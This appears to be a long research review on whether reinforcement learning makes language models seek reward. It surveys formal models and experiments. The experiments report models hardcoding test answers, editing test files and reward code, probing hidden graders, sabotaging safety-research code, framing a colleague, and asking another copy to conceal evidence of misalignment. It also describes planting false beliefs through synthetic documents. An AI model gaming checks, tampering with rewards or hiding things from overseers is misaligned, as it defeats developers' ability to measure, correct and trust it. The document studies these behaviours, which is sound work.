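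The same reasoning can work against reward-seeking. If the task and the reward agree throughout training, the thought "I'm only doing this for the reward" also contributes nothing, so a model might lose it and keep pursuing the task.

Mallen presents all these motives as idealized cases and expects real models to have less clear-cut ones. He also thinks it far from certain that fitness-seekers will arise. If they do, he sees no particular reason to expect them to want reward rather than something closely related to it.

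### Researchers who select for reward

Max H, who writes about AI alignment, argues that the people who design training methods add another pressure towards reward. Even if a trained policy doesn't pursue reward, researchers do when they invent algorithms, compare the rewards that the resulting policies earn, and keep the algorithms that do well. Max H agrees with Turner that current methods don't necessarily produce systems that act to maximize reward, but thinks this selection might bring them closer to doing so.

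Max H guessed that an agent trained with Dreamer to find cheese in a maze would look more like a reward maximizer than the agents Langosco and colleagues trained. Dreamer is a reinforcement learning algorithm that learns a model of its environment and trains a policy inside it. He reasoned that its developers worked hard to make it earn high rewards, whereas Langosco and colleagues only needed an algorithm good enough to produce agents they could study. Turner agreed that the researchers' role was worth pointing out, but he recalled having already considered it and concluded that the pressure people apply was probably too weak to produce policies that care about reward. He said he might accept a bet on the Dreamer prediction.

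Turner's answer concerns how strong the pressure is, but it is also doubtful that the pressure favors reward-seeking. An algorithm can do well on dozens of games by training a separate policy for each, and each policy need only learn its own game. Researchers who choose that algorithm for its high scores are selecting a general training method, which can work without any of its policies having a general desire for reward. PPO became popular because it trains policies that earn a lot of reward, yet it also trained the agent that ran past the coin. The pressure Max H describes is likely to matter more when researchers judge an algorithm by how well a single policy handles new tasks and new graders, because a policy that can work out what each grader rewards would then have an advantage.

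## Models of the competition between reward-seeking and task-directed reasoning

Whether reward-seeking becomes dominant depends partly on timing. Reasoning about reward might earn more reward than any alternative and still not become dominant, because it is so rare at the start that the model learns its tasks some other way first. In 2026, researchers published simple mathematical models of this competition, and one group set up a similar competition in real language models.

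### Two kinds of attempt

*Physics of RL*, a 2026 post, divides a model's attempts at a task into two kinds. In a reward-seeking attempt, the model reasons about how to get reward and acts on its conclusions. In any other attempt, it relies on what it has learned about that sort of task. Let p be the probability of a reward-seeking attempt, s₁ the success rate of reward-seeking attempts and s₂ the success rate of the others. If success earns a reward of 1, the expected reward is

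J = p·s₁ + (1 − p)·s₂

Training changes p through its log-odds, z = log(p/(1 − p)). A small rise in z raises p by p(1 − p) times as much, and a small rise in p raises J by s₁ − s₂ times as much. The push that training gives z, before scaling by the learning rate, is therefore

p(1 − p)(s₁ − s₂)

The difference s₁ − s₂ is the skill gap. Suppose s₁ is 0.9 and s₂ is 0.6, perhaps because many tests are faulty and thinking about the grader helps the model pass them. If half of the attempts are reward-seeking, the push is 0.075. If only 1% are, the push is about 0.003, or 25 times smaller.

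Meanwhile the other attempts improve. Each success rate has its own log-odds, and the same training steps push it up by p·s₁(1 − s₁) for reward-seeking attempts and (1 − p)·s₂(1 − s₂) for the rest, so the model gets better at whatever it does often. When p is 1%, the push on the log-odds of s₂ is 0.238, about 80 times the push on z. If training follows these formulas, s₂ reaches 0.9 when p has risen only to 1.01%, and then overtakes s₁ because reward-seeking attempts have been trained so little. If s₁ and s₂ had stayed at 0.9 and 0.6, reward-seeking would eventually have made up half of all attempts, but only after about 30 times as much training as s₂ needed to catch up with s₁.

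Some skills are easier to learn than others, so the model multiplies the push on each success rate by a constant called its learnability. On a single task, reward-seeking can win if it starts with a higher success rate and the other attempts improve slowly. It can also win without that initial advantage if its own success rate improves fast enough, but this is difficult when reward-seeking is rare. If both success rates start at 0.6 and p is 1%, reward-seeking attempts need 99 times the learnability of the others to keep up.

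One commenter on the post suggested that reward-seeking might be so learnable because a model that thinks about reward may try better strategies and apply what it learns in one setting to another. The commenter also thought it quite plausible that narrower drives would do better, because they would make the most effective strategies easier to notice and learn.

### More varied training

When a model trains on many tasks at once, an update on one task can also affect its behaviour on others, which *Physics of RL* calls transfer. If a model earns a reward on a sonnet after thinking about who will grade it, it may become more inclined to think about graders when it writes programs. Suppose there are N similar tasks, and an update on one has a fraction c of its effect on each of the others. The total effect on each task is then 1 + c(N − 1) times what it would be if the model trained on that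 task alone.

Suppose the tendency to seek reward transfers perfectly between tasks, while ordinary skill doesn't transfer at all. With 100 tasks and p at 1%, the push on z is 0.297 instead of 0.003, larger than the 0.238 push on the log-odds of s₂. The table shows how many tasks it takes for reward-seeking to reach half of all attempts by the time the other attempts succeed as often. For simplicity, s₁ stays at 0.9, and s₂ again starts at 0.6.

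| Starting probability of reward-seeking | Tasks needed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 87 |
| 0.1% | about 850 |
| 0.01% | about 8,500 |

If reward-seeking starts out ten times rarer, training needs about ten times as many tasks to make it common. This relationship is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes, and *Physics of RL* reports roughly such a line from its own calculations. It also reports similar behaviour in simulations where tasks differ in their starting success rates and in how closely they resemble one another. The paper hypothesises that more diverse reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge, even in a model that starts with very little of it.

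The numbers in the table depend heavily on what transfers between tasks. If an update to the tendency to seek reward has only a tenth of its effect on other tasks, a model that starts at 1% needs 858 tasks instead of 87. If ordinary skills transferred as well as reward-seeking, adding identical tasks would speed up both equally and leave the outcome unchanged. Skill at writing sonnets probably doesn't help much with programming, but following instructions and checking one's work help with both.

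### What the result assumes

The result about diversity relies on several assumptions:

- Every attempt either is reward-seeking or isn't, and one number per task describes the tendency.
- Reward-seeking attempts succeed more often at the start, at least on average across tasks.
- Both kinds of attempt could eventually succeed every time.
- Getting better at one kind of attempt doesn't make the model better at the other.
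- Transfers from different tasks simply add up.
- Thinking about reward costs nothing.
- The model trains on all the tasks in parallel.

The author is not very concerned about the last of these, because a curriculum of increasingly difficult tasks produced much the same behaviour. The assumption that the two skills develop separately is more doubtful, and the author calls it "probably pretty unrealistic". A reward-seeking model still has to write a good sonnet to earn the reward for one, so practice at writing sonnets should also make its reward-seeking attempts succeed more often. The author thinks allowing for this would make reward-seeking easier to reach.

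A commenter wanted the model to include a penalty for each skill, which could favour either reward-seeking or task-directed reasoning. If one general skill of seeking reward could replace hundreds of separate skills, training might favour it however rare it was at the start. But if seeking reward on each task also requires the ordinary skill for that task, the AI gains little by also thinking about reward. The second case seems more realistic for tasks with accurate graders, such as finding a bug.

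The skill gap between reward-seeking and task-directed reasoning is more likely to persist when graders are faulty. Apollo Research's *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* (2026) suggests that reward-seeking is hard to remove from a capable model because trainers can't reward the model for not trying to get reward. The researchers also expect reward-seeking to gain an advantage whenever the model notices that what earns reward is not what its developers intended.

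One possible remedy is inoculation prompting, in which the trainers tell the model during training that the rewarded behaviour is what they want. This narrows the gap in behaviour between a model that is merely following instructions and one that is seeking reward. Apollo Research hypothesises, but has not shown, that this will slow the growth of reward-seeking without stopping it, and that it could even speed up that growth where the model hadn't noticed any conflict.

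Another objection to *Physics of RL* is that reward-seeking isn't the only thing that transfers between tasks. A commenter gave the example of arithmetic, which is useful on many tasks and doesn't involve seeking reward. As in the earlier example with 50 tasks, training on many tasks could favour other general patterns just as much, but this model includes only reward-seeking.

The author told a reader that by reward-seeking the model means only thinking about the grading process and optimizing for it, as opposed to taking actions that lead to reward. A reward-seeker might behave well, for example if it asked itself what a good grader would reward, so an AI with p near 100% would not necessarily be a reward optimizer in Turner's sense. The reader objected that this distinction merges the question of whether an AI plans ahead with that of whether it treats the grading process as part of the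 world that it could change. If reward depended on a user's heart rate, sleep and step count, an AI that plans ahead but takes this scoring rule as fixed might force the user to exercise. An AI that doesn't plan at all might interfere with its reward by accident, get reinforced for it and do it more often.

### The advantage of a head start

The AI safety group Geodesic studies how far a good starting point, built before the main reinforcement learning, can protect an AI from problems that arise later. In July 2026, it published a mathematical model of why the starting point matters. In this model, a policy chooses among several patterns of behaviour. As in the policy with three actions, a softmax over logits determines the probabilities. Pattern i has probability πᵢ and earns an average reward of Rᵢ.

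Under REINFORCE, drawing pattern i changes its logit in proportion to Rᵢ(1 − πᵢ), while drawing another pattern j changes it in proportion to −Rⱼπᵢ. Weighting each case by its probability and adding them up gives the average push on logit i:

πᵢ(Rᵢ − average reward)

A pattern therefore gains if it earns more than the policy's current average, and it gains faster if it is already common.

The second effect matters most when two patterns earn the same reward. Suppose patterns A and B both earn a reward of 1 and start at 20% and 10%, while a third pattern, at 70%, earns nothing. The average reward is 0.3, so the pushes on A and B are 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 and 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07. A's lead grows even though B earns the same reward. By the time the third pattern has fallen to 1%, A is at 92.5% and B at 6.5%, so A has gone from twice B's share to about 14 times B's share.

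In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) proved that when two patterns tie for the highest reward and some other pattern earns less, the ratio between them always shifts towards the one that started ahead. The proof covers the average update in very small steps. They also showed that tied patterns keep their original ratio under the natural gradient, which measures a step by how much it changes the policy's probabilities rather than how far it moves the logits. In the example, A and B would then approach 67% and 33%. A language model's parameters aren't a short list of logits, so researchers have to measure how quickly a head start grows in practice.

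In *Physics of RL*, by contrast, the push on z is zero when s₁ equals s₂. But if neither kind of attempt succeeds every time, the more common kind gets more practice and improves faster, so s₁ and s₂ become unequal. Both models therefore favour the kind of attempt the policy already makes more often, although in *Physics of RL* the rarer kind can overtake it by being easier to learn.

Chance matters too, because real training samples a limited number of attempts at each step. Geodesic simulated policies in which two equally good patterns began with the same probability. Some runs ended up strongly favouring one pattern and some the other, depending on what the policy sampled early in training. Larger batches and smaller steps reduced this variation. Rare patterns are also at a disadvantage, because training can reinforce a pattern only after the policy has tried it. If the model writes 64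 answers to each question, as in the DeepSeekMath experiments, and each answer has a 1% chance of being reward-seeking, about 53% of questions will get no reward-seeking answers.

### When gaming always works

Geodesic then considered patterns that earn different rewards. A model can attempt tasks honestly, but it can only succeed on 80% of them, so honest attempts earn 0.8 on average. It can also game the specification, which always works and earns 1.0. Otherwise it fails and earns nothing.

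Suppose honest attempts start at 10%, gaming at 1% and failure at 89%. The average reward is 0.09. Honest attempts get a push of 0.071 and gaming gets about 0.009, so honest attempts grow much faster even though they earn less per attempt. If training follows the average update, honest attempts rise to 98.5% and gaming falls to about 0.5%. A developer who stopped training at that point would have a model that nearly always tries to do the task.

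If training continues, gaming eventually stops declining and starts to grow. With honest attempts at 99%, gaming at 1% and failures gone, the average reward is 0.802. Honest attempts now earn slightly less than average, so they become less common while gaming becomes more common. In the example, gaming falls to just under 0.3% before it begins to recover, and it matches honest attempts only after about 25 times as much training as honest attempts needed to reach 98.5%. In this model, the behavior with the highest reward always becomes dominant eventually, but a good starting point can delay that for a long time. In Geodesic's simulations with limited samples, some runs learned gaming early from starting points that would have been safe under the average update.

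Turner and Christiano disagree partly about which of these stages matters. Christiano argues that the rule that earns more reward wins over time, which describes the end of training. Turner emphasizes what a network already does, and this better fits the long period before that.

### The same behaviour for different reasons

The grader usually scores what a model does, not why. Geodesic models this with three patterns of thought: one that usually fails, one that does the task for the intended reason, and one that does it for another reason, such as wanting a high score. The last two produce the same behavior in training, and so earn the same reward, but produce different behavior afterwards.

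Suppose, as in the tied example, that the intended motive starts at 20% and the other motive at 10%, and that only the intended motive leads the model to do the task outside training. When success in training reaches 99%, the model will do the task about 92.5% of the time outside training. If the starting shares are swapped, success in training follows the same path, but the figure outside training falls to about 6.5%. In Geodesic's simulations, runs with three different starting mixtures looked the same throughout training, but only the one that began with more of the intended motive behaved well afterwards.

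The result depends on the competing motives earning exactly the same reward. Geodesic suggests that a model which only pretends to share its trainers' aims may sometimes slip during training and act on its real ones. The honest motive would then earn slightly more reward, and it might become dominant even if it started out much weaker. Faulty graders would have the opposite effect, giving more reward to a motive that aims for a high score.

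### Alice and Bob

Barzdukas and colleagues tested whether real language models behave like these mixtures. They used supervised fine-tuning to teach Gemma 3 1B, a small open model, two ways of answering multiple-choice science questions. The questions were the same except for an opening label, "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B". Responses that began "I am Alice" gave the right answer on A questions and refused on B questions, while those that began "I am Bob" did the reverse. After training on 1,500 examples, the model answered as Alice about half the time and as Bob the other half.

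The researchers then trained the model with GRPO on 480 questions labelled A, rewarding correct answers but not the use of either name. The model came to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy on A questions rose from 40% to 63%, close to the original model's 65.1%, and its accuracy on B questions fell from 40% to 0%. Training on B questions had the opposite effect. The two sets of questions differed only in their labels, so the model hadn't lost the ability to answer B questions.

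The same pattern appeared in other versions of the experiment:

| Version | Accuracy on trained questions | Accuracy on other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, A and B labels | 40.0% → 63.0% | 40.4% → 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B, A and B labels | 46.4% → 91.8% | 44.3% → 0% |
| Gemma 3 4B, reading and science questions without labels | 17.2% → 34.3% | 36.5% → 0% |
| Gemma 4 E4B, reasoning in English or Chinese | 38% → 87% | 55% → 11% |

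The language version is the most relevant to reward-seeking because it concerns how a model reasons. The model had learned to answer A questions correctly when it reasoned in English and B questions correctly when it reasoned in Chinese. The researchers then rewarded only final answers to B questions. Reasoning in Chinese rose from 42% to 97% on B questions. It also rose from 40% to 95% on A questions, where it led the model to refuse.

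A larger experiment used six labels and twenty patterns, each of which answered questions with three of the labels and refused the rest. The researchers trained the model on labels A, D and F. Only one pattern answered all three, and the model came to use it almost exclusively. Accuracy rose to roughly 60% on those labels and fell to zero on the others. Varied training favoured the pattern that worked on every training task, as the argument about diversity predicts. But none of the twenty patterns answered questions with all six labels. Such a pattern would have done equally well in training, and the outcome would have depended on which of the two was more common at the start.

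A third experiment included a tie of this kind. Each question was labeled with a year, and the fine-tuning data showed three patterns of behavior, which were to answer questions up to 2024, 2025 or 2026 and refuse later ones. These patterns made up 80%, 15% and 5% of the data. When the researchers trained the model on 2025 questions, the 2025 and 2026 patterns were equally good, and the 2025 pattern, which had started ahead, reached 81%. If the two had kept their ratio of 3 to 1, it could have reached at most 75%, so its lead may have grown. This is weak evidence, because the fine-tuned model may not have matched the proportions in the data exactly. Further training on 2026 questions raised the 2026 pattern to 96%, but accuracy on 2027 questions stayed at zero throughout.

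These experiments show that reinforcement learning can select among patterns a language model already has, and that the selected pattern can produce bad behavior in other settings. Because the researchers built the patterns themselves, the experiments don't show how often this happens without such preparation. None of the patterns involved thinking about a grader. In most versions, the model announced its choice in its first few words, which makes the choice unusually similar to a softmax over a short list. Barzdukas and colleagues acknowledge that the set-up is small and artificial, and that they found it hard to remove several of the artificial features at once.

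*Physics of RL* proposes a more direct test. Researchers would choose tasks on which thinking about reward helps a language model, then fine-tune the model to think about reward often enough that a short training run can reinforce it. Training on one task at a time would show whether larger skill gaps make reward-seeking spread faster, and whether it transfers to other tasks better than ordinary skills do. Training on larger sets of tasks would show whether reward-seeking can start at a lower probability and still take over, as the diversity hypothesis predicts.

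## What reward hacking and reward tampering show about a model's goal

Language models often cheat on programming tasks, and some people think this refutes Turner. One critic wrote that reward is the optimization target for people and language models alike, and that this is why Anthropic's Claude hacks its rewards. Turner replies that nearly all the cheating so far is specification gaming, such as hardcoding the answers to tests, whereas his essay was about systems whose goal is the reward signal itself. He admits that he nearly made the same mistake as his critics, and had drafted a post conceding that some of his predictions were wrong before he remembered that the essay wasn't about specification gaming.

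Turner correctly describes what his essay claimed. But specification gaming could still be evidence that a model wants reward, since a model that wanted reward would often game its tests. The strength of that evidence depends on what else could lead a model to game them.

### Three explanations of a hardcoded answer

One faulty test expects 20 as the smallest of 10, 20 and 0. If a model hardcodes 20, its goal may be to get the reward for passing. Its goal may instead be to pass the tests, whether or not passing brings a reward. Or it may have neither goal, only a habit of special-casing any test that fails. The program and the reward are the same in all three cases.

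Changing the circumstances would distinguish these explanations. If the model learned that a person would grade the program by reading it, a wish for reward would lead it to return 0, the correct answer, while the habit or a wish to pass the tests would still lead it to return 20. If a new kind of test made special-casing impossible, the habit would be useless, but either wish would give the model a reason to look for another trick.

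Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, built programming tasks whose tests contradict the written instructions, so a model can pass only by cheating. They told the models to put the instructions ahead of the tests. OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the tasks in one set, based on real software projects, but on only 2.9% in a comparable set of short, self-contained problems. Cheating also depended heavily on the prompt. On another set of short problems, GPT-5 cheated up to 92% of the time under looser prompts, and 1% of the time when the prompt told it to stop and explain if a test was wrong. The same change lowered o3's cheating rate from more than 85% to 33%. On a set of software-project tasks, GPT-5's rate fell from 54% to 9% when it could flag a faulty task for a person and stop work.

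A model determined to pass its tests by any means would not stop cheating because of one more instruction, so these results are evidence against that explanation for GPT-5 and weaker evidence against it for o3. They reveal less about whether either model wants reward, because a model that wanted reward might take the strict prompt as a hint that the grader would penalize cheating. To distinguish obedience from reward-seeking, researchers have to change what a model believes about its grader while keeping its instructions the same.

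Some hacking looks much more like a habit. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), researchers trained two of Alibaba's small Qwen models with an extra sentence in the prompt that said the test would pass perfectly. The models hacked in nearly every attempt during training and almost stopped when the researchers removed the sentence. *Countdown-Code* describes the behaviour as "prompt-conditioned rather than deeply internalized". If training had made reward these models' goal, they would probably have kept hacking without the sentence.

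A habit can also spread beyond the cases in which a model learned it. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* fine-tuned models on one set of exploits and tested them on others. Qwen models hacked the new problems more often only when asked to, so they seem to have learned how to hack but gained little inclination to do it. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models hacked more often whether or not they were asked.

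Failure may trigger reward hacking. *Breaking Bad* (Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) used everyday stories without any hacking in them to find a pattern of internal activity that tracks how badly a task is going. In three open models, this "task badness" rose as failures accumulated, and on very hard or impossible programming tasks it rose over the turns before a hack. Subtracting a moderate amount of it made a Qwen model cheat less, but subtracting more led the model to read failing tests as passing. In GPT-OSS-20B, the pattern did not distinguish runs that ended in a hack from runs that failed without cheating.

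These findings fit a learned reaction to failure, but a model that wanted reward might also try the honest solution first and cheat when it didn't work. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) offers some support for the reward explanation. In its programming environment, models hacked visibly only if probing also showed that they had learned to model their evaluator. A small Qwen model showed little sign of this and hacked only 8% of the time. But the comparison is partly between small and large models, and a larger model may be better at both hacking and modeling its evaluator without either causing the other.

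### Where gaming becomes tampering

Turner's claim that nearly all the cheating is specification gaming also depends on where the line between gaming and tampering is drawn. On one set of impossible tasks, Zhong and colleagues found that Claude models and Qwen3-Coder did more than 79% of their cheating by editing the test files, despite an instruction not to. If those files determined the reward in training, editing them would be reward tampering, because it would change the mechanism that computes the reward. This modest kind of tampering would then be quite common. Turner's examples of tampering are more drastic, such as overwriting a reward function so that it always returns the largest possible number.

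A reader of Turner's follow-up described a similar case, in which an AI told to make a function run faster overwrote the timer so that it showed zero. The reader doubted that Turner's distinction was natural. Another reader replied that a timer, like a camera, is an input to the reward function, so the AI had deceived the grader without altering it. That seems a reasonable way to classify the timer, but it works less well for a test file, which contains the rule for what counts as correct. We can't infer the AI's motive from either classification.

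Recent models put effort into finding out how graders work. METR (2026), which measures what AI systems can do, reported in June that it had detected cheating at a higher rate in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same software. METR counts a model as cheating if it exploits bugs in the evaluation or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

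Because of the cheating, METR could not measure the model's ability with any confidence. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, with an enormous margin of error. METR also notes that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats.

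In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. In August, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt judged in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents mainly wanted to understand how an automated scorer worked.

A fixed habit of special-casing tests can't account for this kind of investigation. The models must have a more flexible goal, which could be to get reward or to succeed by whatever standard the scorer applies. Cheating in an outside evaluation like METR's is some evidence for the second, because such an evaluation doesn't update the model, so a model that detected it was in one would have no reward to gain. But the model might not detect this, or it might treat every score as though it came from training, as Mallen suggests some reward-seekers would.

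One of Turner's readers proposed an intermediate view, that models like o3 want to "solve the task" but their idea of the task is closer to what earned reward in training than to what the user intended. The reader thought o3 probably wouldn't seize control of its reward signal, but worried that stronger versions of this tendency would be dangerous for much the same reasons as a real desire for reward. This view fits the evidence on cheating at least as well as Turner's account or his critics'.

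### A model that rewrote its reward

The best-known experiment on reward tampering is *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), by Denison and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained a model on a series of tasks that it could game in increasingly serious ways. Early on it could earn reward by agreeing with a user's political views, and later by editing a checklist to hide that it hadn't done the work. They then gave it a new task, in which it could see and edit the code that set its reward.

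Turner reports that the model changed the code in 8 of 33,000 trials and says his essay predicted this. The paper reports 45 of 32,768 trials, or about one in 730. In 7 of those 45 cases the model also edited the tests that would have exposed the change, and Turner's figure may come from this smaller group. A comparison model that had not trained on the earlier tasks never tampered in 100,000 trials.

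Even with the corrected count, the model usually did not tamper with its reward. If it had cared about reward above all else and understood that it could give itself any amount, it should have tampered far more often. The result is therefore evidence against a strong and general desire for reward in this model, but it is weaker evidence than the number of trials suggests, because we don't know how often the model recognized the opportunity. If it recognized the opportunity in only 1% of trials, it tampered in about 14% of those.

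A low rate of tampering before training on a task is also weak evidence of the rate afterwards. If a model writes 64 answers to each question, as in GRPO, and tampers in one attempt out of 730, about 8% of questions will have at least one tampered answer. If a single tampered answer gets a reward of 1 and the other 63 get nothing, that answer gets a multiplier of 7.9, and the update makes tampering more likely. Denison and colleagues measured how often the model tampered without having been rewarded for it, but not what happens if training goes on to reward it.

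Critics of Turner can point to the difference between the two models. Rewards for flattery and false checklists made one model somewhat more likely to rewrite its reward code, though no one had trained it to do so. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) note in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* that neither retraining the model not to game the earlier tasks nor training it to be harmless eliminated the tampering. They also consider the evidence weak, because the experimenters designed the sequence of tasks to encourage such behaviour, and ordinary training may not include a similar sequence.

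The 45 cases of reward tampering, like a hardcoded test, don't show whether the model's goal is reward. A model that has learned to edit a checklist to look successful may edit a reward file for the same reason, without wanting the reward itself.

### What a reward for hacking can strengthen

Rewarding a model for hacking can change it in ways that have nothing to do with reward. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic taught a pretrained model about several hacks, either through the prompt or by training it on synthetic documents that described them. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on some of Anthropic's real programming environments, where those hacks worked.

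The model learned to hack, as the researchers expected. It also began to cooperate with malicious users, reason about harmful goals and pretend to share its developers' aims. When the researchers asked it to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. This is an example of emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly much more widely.

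None of this wider behaviour earned reward in training. A desire for reward could explain why the model hacked, but it doesn't obviously explain why the model would help a malicious stranger. A more natural explanation is that the updates strengthened whatever the model associated with cheating, including its idea of what kind of AI cheats.

The researchers tested this idea with inoculation prompting, which means describing hacking as acceptable in the training prompt. The model still learned to hack, but the wider misalignment largely disappeared. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) found the same effect in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. They trained it on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, which it could pass by hardcoding answers or by ending the program before the tests ran. By the end of training, the models that learned to hack did so almost every time.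 Their average misalignment scores across runs were between 0.25 and 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the training prompt said that hacking was fine, the scores were close to those of models that had never learned to hack.

The graders and the hacks were the same in both cases, but the hack meant something different to the model, and this changed what it learned from the rewards. That is good evidence for Turner's general view that the effect of a reward depends on the computations behind the rewarded action. A less interesting possibility is that the model learned to misbehave only when it sees that prompt, as the models in *Countdown-Code* did with hacking.

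Changing how a model describes hacking isn't enough to prevent misalignment. Jose and Stastny trained another version of Llama on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented hacking as compatible with good behaviour. Its answers then described hacking favourably and endorsed its own hacks, even when challenged. But after reinforcement learning, its misalignment scores were between 0.37 and 0.55, higher than those of the models that had not been trained on the documents.

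The link between hacking and wider misalignment also varies a lot between models. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute repeated Anthropic's experiment with open models. Most of their models learned to hack, but few became badly misaligned. In the worst test, the model could frame a human colleague for breaking financial rules to expand its own role. One version of a small Olmo model did so 65% of the time, compared with 15% for a larger version in a similar run. According to Jose and Stastny, the institute's researchers saw no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that versions of GPT-4o and o3-mini trained to hack were more likely to deceive users about tools and to sabotage oversight, yet scored 0% on the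 paper's main test of misalignment.

### When a model writes about reward

The most direct evidence would seem to be a model's written reasoning, since some models openly discuss how to get a high score. Turner gives the example "To get higher reward, I should do X" and lists four things it could mean:

- The model is using "reward" loosely, to mean doing well.
- It is repeating a pattern from pretraining, where AIs in the text often talk about reward.
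- It wants reward as a means to something else, such as keeping its present goals.
- It wants reward for its own sake.

Turner's essay argued against only the last of these. The third would still make a model reward-seeking in Højmark and colleagues' sense, and would matter for safety. The others might make little difference to what the model does. For example, if "reward" just means doing well, the model should behave the same way when it learns that nobody is scoring it.

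Turner concludes that reading a model's reasoning can't strictly distinguish these possibilities. He is right about a single sentence, but we can learn more from many traces. If a model mentions reward only when it is about to succeed anyway, the mention probably has little effect on what it does. But loose language is a poor explanation if the model repeatedly gives up a correct answer after working out that the grader would score a wrong one higher.

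A model whose reasoning never mentions reward may still be pursuing it. Some of the models that Golechha and colleagues trained wrote out an honest solution in their reasoning, then submitted a hack. This happened more often when training heavily penalized the model for departing from its original behaviour. OpenAI also told METR of incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment, which is another reason for caution.

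### Turner's public prediction

Turner has made his claim testable by predicting that reinforcement learning will not "spontaneously" produce a reward optimizer. The prediction fails if a peer-reviewed paper, a technical report from a major laboratory or a credible replication shows a system trained by reinforcement learning that meets all of these conditions:

1. When it has a clear choice, it prefers more reward without completing the task to completing the task without more reward. It must do so more than 70% of the time across diverse tasks.
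2. The preference arose from standard training. Nobody told the system to maximize reward or fine-tuned it on examples of doing so.
3. The system tries to influence the reward signal itself, for example by tampering with the reward function or deceiving whoever assigns the reward. Finding an unintended solution to the task isn't enough.

A second prediction is about the cause. It fails only if the first prediction fails and there is good evidence that the model wasn't acting out stereotypes about AI. One example of such evidence would be the same result in a model that had never read about AI.

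No result described so far meets these conditions. The model in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* tampered far too rarely, and METR didn't offer GPT-5.6 Sol a choice between reward and the task.

Two experiments with much simpler agents come closer. In *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), researchers gave agents an action that tampered with their reward. All 80 agents, across four versions of the experiment, learned to use it. In two of those versions, all 20 agents solved the task when the action was unavailable. When it was available, only 1 of 20 did in one version and none did in the other. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) reports a similar drop in success among agents that had to find a key and open a door. All 20 training runs solved the task without a free "reset" action, but only 4 did with it, and the agents typically pressed reset more than 45 times per episode. The paper calls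 this "wireheading-like", after the idea of an animal that stimulates its own brain's reward centres.

These agents tampered with their reward at the expense of the task, and nobody had told them to. But each experiment used a narrow set of small artificial worlds, much less varied than Turner's diverse tasks. The results also fit his 2022 concession about a robot that presses its reward button early in training. The agents weren't very good at getting reward, either. In the cases where *Satisfied, Not Solving* computed the best strategy exactly, it was to tamper once or twice and then finish the task. The trained agents typically tampered dozens of times per episode, which looks more like a strongly reinforced habit than a pursuit of the highest score.

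Turner's prediction could hold even if he is wrong about what models want, because his third condition requires tampering and his definition of a reward optimizer doesn't. Suppose a language model knowingly handed in useless work whenever an honest description of the grading rule showed that this would score higher. It would prefer reward to the task, but the prediction would stand because the model wouldn't tamper with the grader or deceive anyone. Turner acknowledges that there are no experimental data on reward optimization without tampering, and that researchers can't yet reliably test for the motive behind a model's choice.

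## Testing whether trained models act on beliefs about their grader

A model whose goal is to write good programs and a model whose goal is its grader's approval will write the same program whenever the grader rewards good ones. But the two models should react differently to new information about the grader. Suppose both learn that the grader prefers one style of code and that the people who use the code prefer another. Only the model that seeks approval then has a reason to switch to the grader's style.

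In July 2026, Højmark and colleagues tested this idea by changing what models believed about their graders, keeping the instructions the same, and counting how often the models changed their behaviour.

### Teaching a model something false

The researchers changed the model's beliefs by synthetic document fine-tuning. In this method, another language model writes thousands of documents set in a world where some claim is true, and the researchers train the model under study to predict that text, much as in pretraining. For each claim, Højmark and colleagues used about 4,600 documents, including news articles, internal memos and academic papers. One was a script for a training video, which included the claim that programs using list comprehensions (a compact way of building a list in Python) pass 96% of the graders' code-quality checks.

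The documents describe what graders reward and never how AI models respond. If they had shown models adopting a style, the model under study might have just copied those models.

Changing one belief at a time gave misleading results. In early experiments, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read documents saying that EU law required list comprehensions. It reasoned that the leadership would want to comply, so it wrote list comprehensions. Models trained to please other authorities changed their behavior by roughly the same amount whichever authority the documents described, so the change didn't reveal whom a model was trying to please. A model that cares only about its users could similarly infer that they like whatever graders reward.

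The researchers therefore fine-tuned one copy of each model on claims that the grader prefers list comprehensions and users prefer ordinary loops, and a second copy on the same claims with the preferences swapped. The table shows how often three idealized models would write list comprehensions.

| Model | Grader prefers comprehensions, users prefer loops | Grader prefers loops, users prefer comprehensions | Gap |
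|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the grader | 100% | 0% | +100 points |
| Follows users | 0% | 100% | −100 points |
| Always writes comprehensions | 100% | 100% | 0 |

A gap in percentage points can hide large shifts when a model already uses a style nearly always or almost never. The researchers therefore report most results in log-odds. If R₁ and R₂ are the rates for the two copies, the log-odds gap is

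Δ = log(R₁/(1 − R₁)) − log(R₂/(1 − R₂))

Rates of 59% and 50% differ by 0.36 in log-odds. Rates of 99% and 90%, also nine points apart, differ by 2.40, because the odds at 99% are eleven times the odds at 90%. The log-odds would be infinite if a copy used a style every time or never, so the researchers add one imaginary sample with the style and one without before calculating each rate.
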